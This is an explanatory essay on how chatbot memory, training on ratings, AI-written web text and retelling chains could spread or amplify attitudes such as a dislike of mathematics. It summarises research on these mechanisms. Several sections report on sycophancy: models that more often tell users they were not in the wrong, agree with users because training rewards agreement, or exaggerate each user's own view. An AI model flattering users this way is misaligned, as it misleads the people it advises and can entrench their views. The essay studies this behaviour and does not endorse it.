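Many chatbots store details about a user and bring them into later conversations. Suppose a student complains about math after a bad test in October, and the chatbot notes "finds math boring". When the student asks in May which courses to take, the model generates its advice from text that includes that note.

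*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested what such notes do. For two weeks, 38 American college students used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, averaging about 90 each. The researchers then gave five models ten stories about personal conflicts, taken from a web forum whose members had judged each writer to be in the wrong. Each story ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

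Each model answered without any context, with a student's full chat history, and with a short memory profile distilled from that history. The last two columns give the change in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | With chat history | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
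| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The profile had a much larger effect than the full history in three of the models, although it contained less information. The profile also came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information about the student. Some of the increase did not depend on information about the student, since filling the context with unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks raised sycophancy by 5 to 15 points in three models.

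In a second test, the students rated how closely explanations of government policy matched their own political views. Adding their chat history made no significant difference on average, but the match was a quarter to half a point closer on a four-point scale when the model had inferred the student's views very accurately. A user's view of mathematics is easy to infer if they complain about algebra every week.

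These results make it plausible that a stored dislike of mathematics would affect later advice, at least in some models, though the results for GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, suggest that this doesn't have to happen. Jain and colleagues could not test the memory features of commercial chatbots, which may select and use notes differently. A simple, direct test would be to add "finds math boring" to half of a set of otherwise identical profiles and compare the courses that a chatbot recommends.

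### Training on ratings and chats

Training on ratings can make a model agree with users much more often, even if raters only mildly prefer agreement. Suppose that raters prefer the reply that agrees with the user in 60 of 100 comparisons. Under the reward formula used in chat training, agreeing replies then score about 0.41 points higher. If the penalty β for departing from the original model is 0.5, perfect training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.41/0.5), or about 2.25. A model that agreed 30% of the time before training would then agree 49% of the time.

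The model may learn from this to agree with users rather than to associate mathematics with boredom. It would then tell a student who loves mathematics that the subject is wonderful. Its answer in a free association task, where nobody has expressed an opinion, might not change.

The default answer would become more negative only if the training examples were skewed towards complaints. If 80 of every 100 users who mention their feelings about mathematics are complaining, most of the rewarded replies will go along with a complaint. Some of that wording could then spread to conversations in which the user hasn't expressed any feelings about mathematics. It is hard to predict how much would spread, as the OLMo 3 results on gender showed.

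Jain and colleagues note that earlier work often attributes sycophancy to training on people's preferences, because people like answers that affirm them. Their results suggest this is only part of the explanation. The models they tested had already been through such training, and memory profiles still made most of them more agreeable.

The company's terms, the type of account and often a privacy setting determine whether a student's chats can be used for training. Companies revise these terms, and products for schools may have their own. Even where the terms allow training, developers can filter the chats or use them for purposes that have little to do with tone.

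This route has the least evidence. To test it, researchers could train one copy of an open model on ratings from students who dislike mathematics and another on ratings from students who like it. They would then ask both copies for associations with "math" without stating any opinion. If the two copies gave the same words, training would have taught them to agree with users without changing their default associations.

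### AI-written text on the web

Attitudes could also reach later models through the web, since many people now publish text that a model has written or edited. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public, multilingual web archive. It used two programs that detect AI-written text and corrected statistically for their errors. It estimated that about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or revised in August 2026, compared with almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

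The growth is uneven. Pages on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, reached 27.5%, while pages on the most connected sites reached 11.6%. University and government pages also contain less AI text than commercial ones. So a tutoring company's blog post about overcoming a fear of fractions is more likely to be AI-written than a university's calculus lecture notes, and it also contains more about how people feel about mathematics.

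The 24% estimate includes pages that a model only revised, so it is not the share of words on the web that models wrote. Developers also select and filter the pages they train on. The estimate therefore gives a sense of scale, but it doesn't measure how much AI-written text about mathematics a new model is trained on.

### Does a bias grow when models train on their own text?

A model trained on another model's output can exaggerate whatever was already common. Suppose 70% of sentences about how mathematics feels are negative, and a model learns this share exactly. If it then writes at temperature 0.5, which squares the odds, 84% of its sentences will be negative. A second model that learns from those sentences and writes at the same temperature will produce 97%. At temperature 0.9, the share rises more slowly, reaching 81% after five rounds. This is only a sketch, because real models choose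 words one at a time, not whole tones. The same process would make text that is 70% positive more positive.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, measured such growth for gender and occupation. They trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 short biographies of people in 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies and trained on them, and the researchers repeated this five times. After each round, they gave it real biographies and had it choose between two professions, such as nurse and physician. If d is the difference between its accuracy for men and for women in one profession, the overall gap is

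gap = √(Σ d² / 28)

Squaring keeps a lead for men in one profession from cancelling a lead for women in another. The table gives the gap in percentage points:

| Text used in each round | At the start | Highest | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 13.2 | 12.6 |
| Real openings continued by the model | 13.2 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Biographies written entirely by the model | 13.2 | 18.8 | 13.5 |

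The comparison with human biographies shows that repeated training alone did not widen the gap. In the runs with real openings, the model wrote only about half of the text on average, yet the gap grew by nearly half. For nurses, the lead in accuracy for women rose from 9 to 43 points. The gap changed less for other professions, and for surgeons a small lead for men disappeared.

In the runs where the model wrote everything, the gap rose and then fell, but the fall probably wasn't a recovery. By the last round, the model scored 24.6% on a general knowledge test with four options per question, about the same as guessing. A model that has lost most of its abilities may lose its stereotypes too. When the researchers instead started each round from a fresh copy, both ways of writing biographies ended with a gap of about 18 or 19 points.

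The experiment is good evidence that training on AI text can strengthen a stereotype. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a commercial model. Such models are thousands of times larger than the one tested, and their training data still includes a great deal of human writing. Earlier studies that Proskurina and colleagues review found that keeping enough human text can prevent or limit the general decline in quality from training on AI text. The experiment also tested a stereotype about who does which job, which may respond to this training differently from a negative tone about mathematics.

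### Does retelling make text more negative?

Before AI text reaches a new model's training data, other models may summarise or rewrite it. Psychologists study retelling with transmission chains, a laboratory version of the telephone game in which each participant retells the previous participant's version. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) ran such chains with ChatGPT, asking it to summarise a story, then its own summary, then that second summary.

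In a story about a girl flying to Australia, ChatGPT kept about 12 percentage points more of the negative details, such as a neighbour with a nasty cold, than of the positive ones, such as a move to business class. It also tended to make ambiguous events negative. In a story about a married couple, it kept about 6 percentage points more of the details that fitted gender stereotypes. People had shown the same preferences in earlier experiments with these stories.

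Most of the change happened in the first summary, so a text can lose its pleasant parts without being summarized many times. If a student writes about a dreadful exam and an enjoyable puzzle, a single summary might keep only the exam. However, the study used only a few stories, one instruction and the January 2023 version of ChatGPT.

Later studies do not support a general drift towards the negative. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* found that the emotions in ChatGPT's retellings stayed stable. In that study, 1,068 people judged whole retellings, including anything the reteller had made up, whereas Acerbi and Stubbersfield had counted which original details survived. Both results could be right if ChatGPT kept the unpleasant details but added new material that balanced them.

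Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with six models. They fitted a line that predicts a property of the last text from the same property of the first:

last = I + s × first

When s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process pulls every text towards the same value, I / (1 − s). With I = 0.3 and s = 0.5, for example, positivity would settle at 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. Rude language nearly vanished in these chains. Texts largely kept their tone when the models only had to rephrase them, but moved towards a more positive tone when the models had to continue them or take inspiration from them.

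*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) reports the most recent chains, which used Gemini 3 Flash and ran for 100 steps. They started from five versions of a post about changing jobs, each expressing anger, anxiety, disgust, joy or hope. Another model rated the results from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). The angry post's rating rose from 1.3 to 2.2, while the joyful one's stayed close to 7. Disgust almost disappeared. After 100 steps, 96% of the anxious texts still read as anxious. The researchers then asked for one more version of these texts, written for a human reader, and only 27% still read as anxious, while more than half read as hopeful.

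A student's post about dreading algebra might therefore stay negative through many retellings between models, then become encouraging just before anyone reads it. In a related experiment, however, an excited post that mixed "thrilled" with "terrified" became more negative, falling from 5.9 to 3.0, slightly below neutral.

There is less evidence from text that people published. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) reports that petitions became modestly more positive in tone after the platform added an AI writing tool. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey of earlier research, reports that AI text is consistently more neutral than human text, but that studies disagree about whether it is more positive or negative. On this evidence, AI text could just as easily reduce the share of web text that complains about mathematics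 as increase it.

### A simple model of the cycle

Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe a vicious loop in which biased outputs influence people's decisions, and the results enter the text and ratings used to train the next model. Their argument draws on separate studies and doesn't test the loop itself. In their 2025 paper on association networks, Abramski and colleagues raise the same worry, especially where a model's biases are stronger than people's.

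Let u be users' average distance from a neutral view of mathematics, with negative numbers for dislike. The model's output is m = bu, so b measures how far the model exaggerates or softens what users think. Users then move a fraction a of the way towards the model:

new u = u + a(m − u) = u(1 + a(b − 1))

If b is 1, nothing changes. Dislike grows only if b is greater than 1. The ratings from 2023 supply some positions, with 3 as the neutral point. The Italian students, at 1.8, have u = −1.2. The value a = 0.1 is invented, and so is the last row of the table:

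| Model's position m | b | u after one round | u after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 (GPT-3) | 1 | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| −1.0 (ChatGPT) | 0.83 | −1.18 | −1.01 |
| +0.3 (GPT-4) | −0.25 | −1.05 | −0.32 |
| −1.44 (invented) | 1.2 | −1.22 | −1.46 |

The last column assumes that developers retrain the model after every round and that b stays the same. Without retraining, m would stay fixed and users could never move past it, so their dislike in the invented case would level off at −1.44.

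None of the three real models had a b above 1 for mathematics, so on these ratings they would have left students' dislike unchanged or reduced it. Exaggeration does occur on other subjects. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, people leaned 3 points towards "more sad" and the program leaned 15, so b was about 5. For the occupations Thaler and colleagues studied, b is about 1.4 if the training text stands in for users.

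### What the simple model leaves out

Chat training can add a pleasant tone that does not depend on what users think. If it adds a constant c, then m = bu + c. If users start at −1.2, with b = 1.2 and c = 0.5, the model exaggerates their dislike but still ends up at −0.94, and one round moves users to about −1.17. The pleasant tone could therefore both hide the exaggeration and outweigh its effect on users.

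A chatbot that agrees with each user separately can also push groups of users further apart without changing the average attitude. Suppose half of the students are at −1.2 and half at +1.2, and the chatbot exaggerates each student's own view, with b = 1.5. After one round they are at −1.26 and +1.26, and the average is still zero. This is more likely when the chatbot has memory than in a single anonymous conversation, because it can tailor its replies to what each student has said before.

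The fraction a is unlikely to be the same for everyone or in both directions. The experiments on gender stereotypes suggest that people move more readily towards a stereotype than away from it, which would weaken the benefit of a model like GPT-4. Teachers, parents and exam results also affect students' attitudes, possibly much more than a chatbot does. The values of m are also uncertain because they come from a word task, not from tutoring.

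Perhaps the most serious omission is how certain students are of their views. When a chatbot agrees exactly with a student, b is 1 and u does not move, so the conversation counts as harmless in the arithmetic. But the student may come away surer that mathematics is boring, and less willing to give it another chance with a better teacher. Researchers could check for this by asking students what they think of mathematics and how sure they are, before and after they talk with a chatbot that agrees with them.
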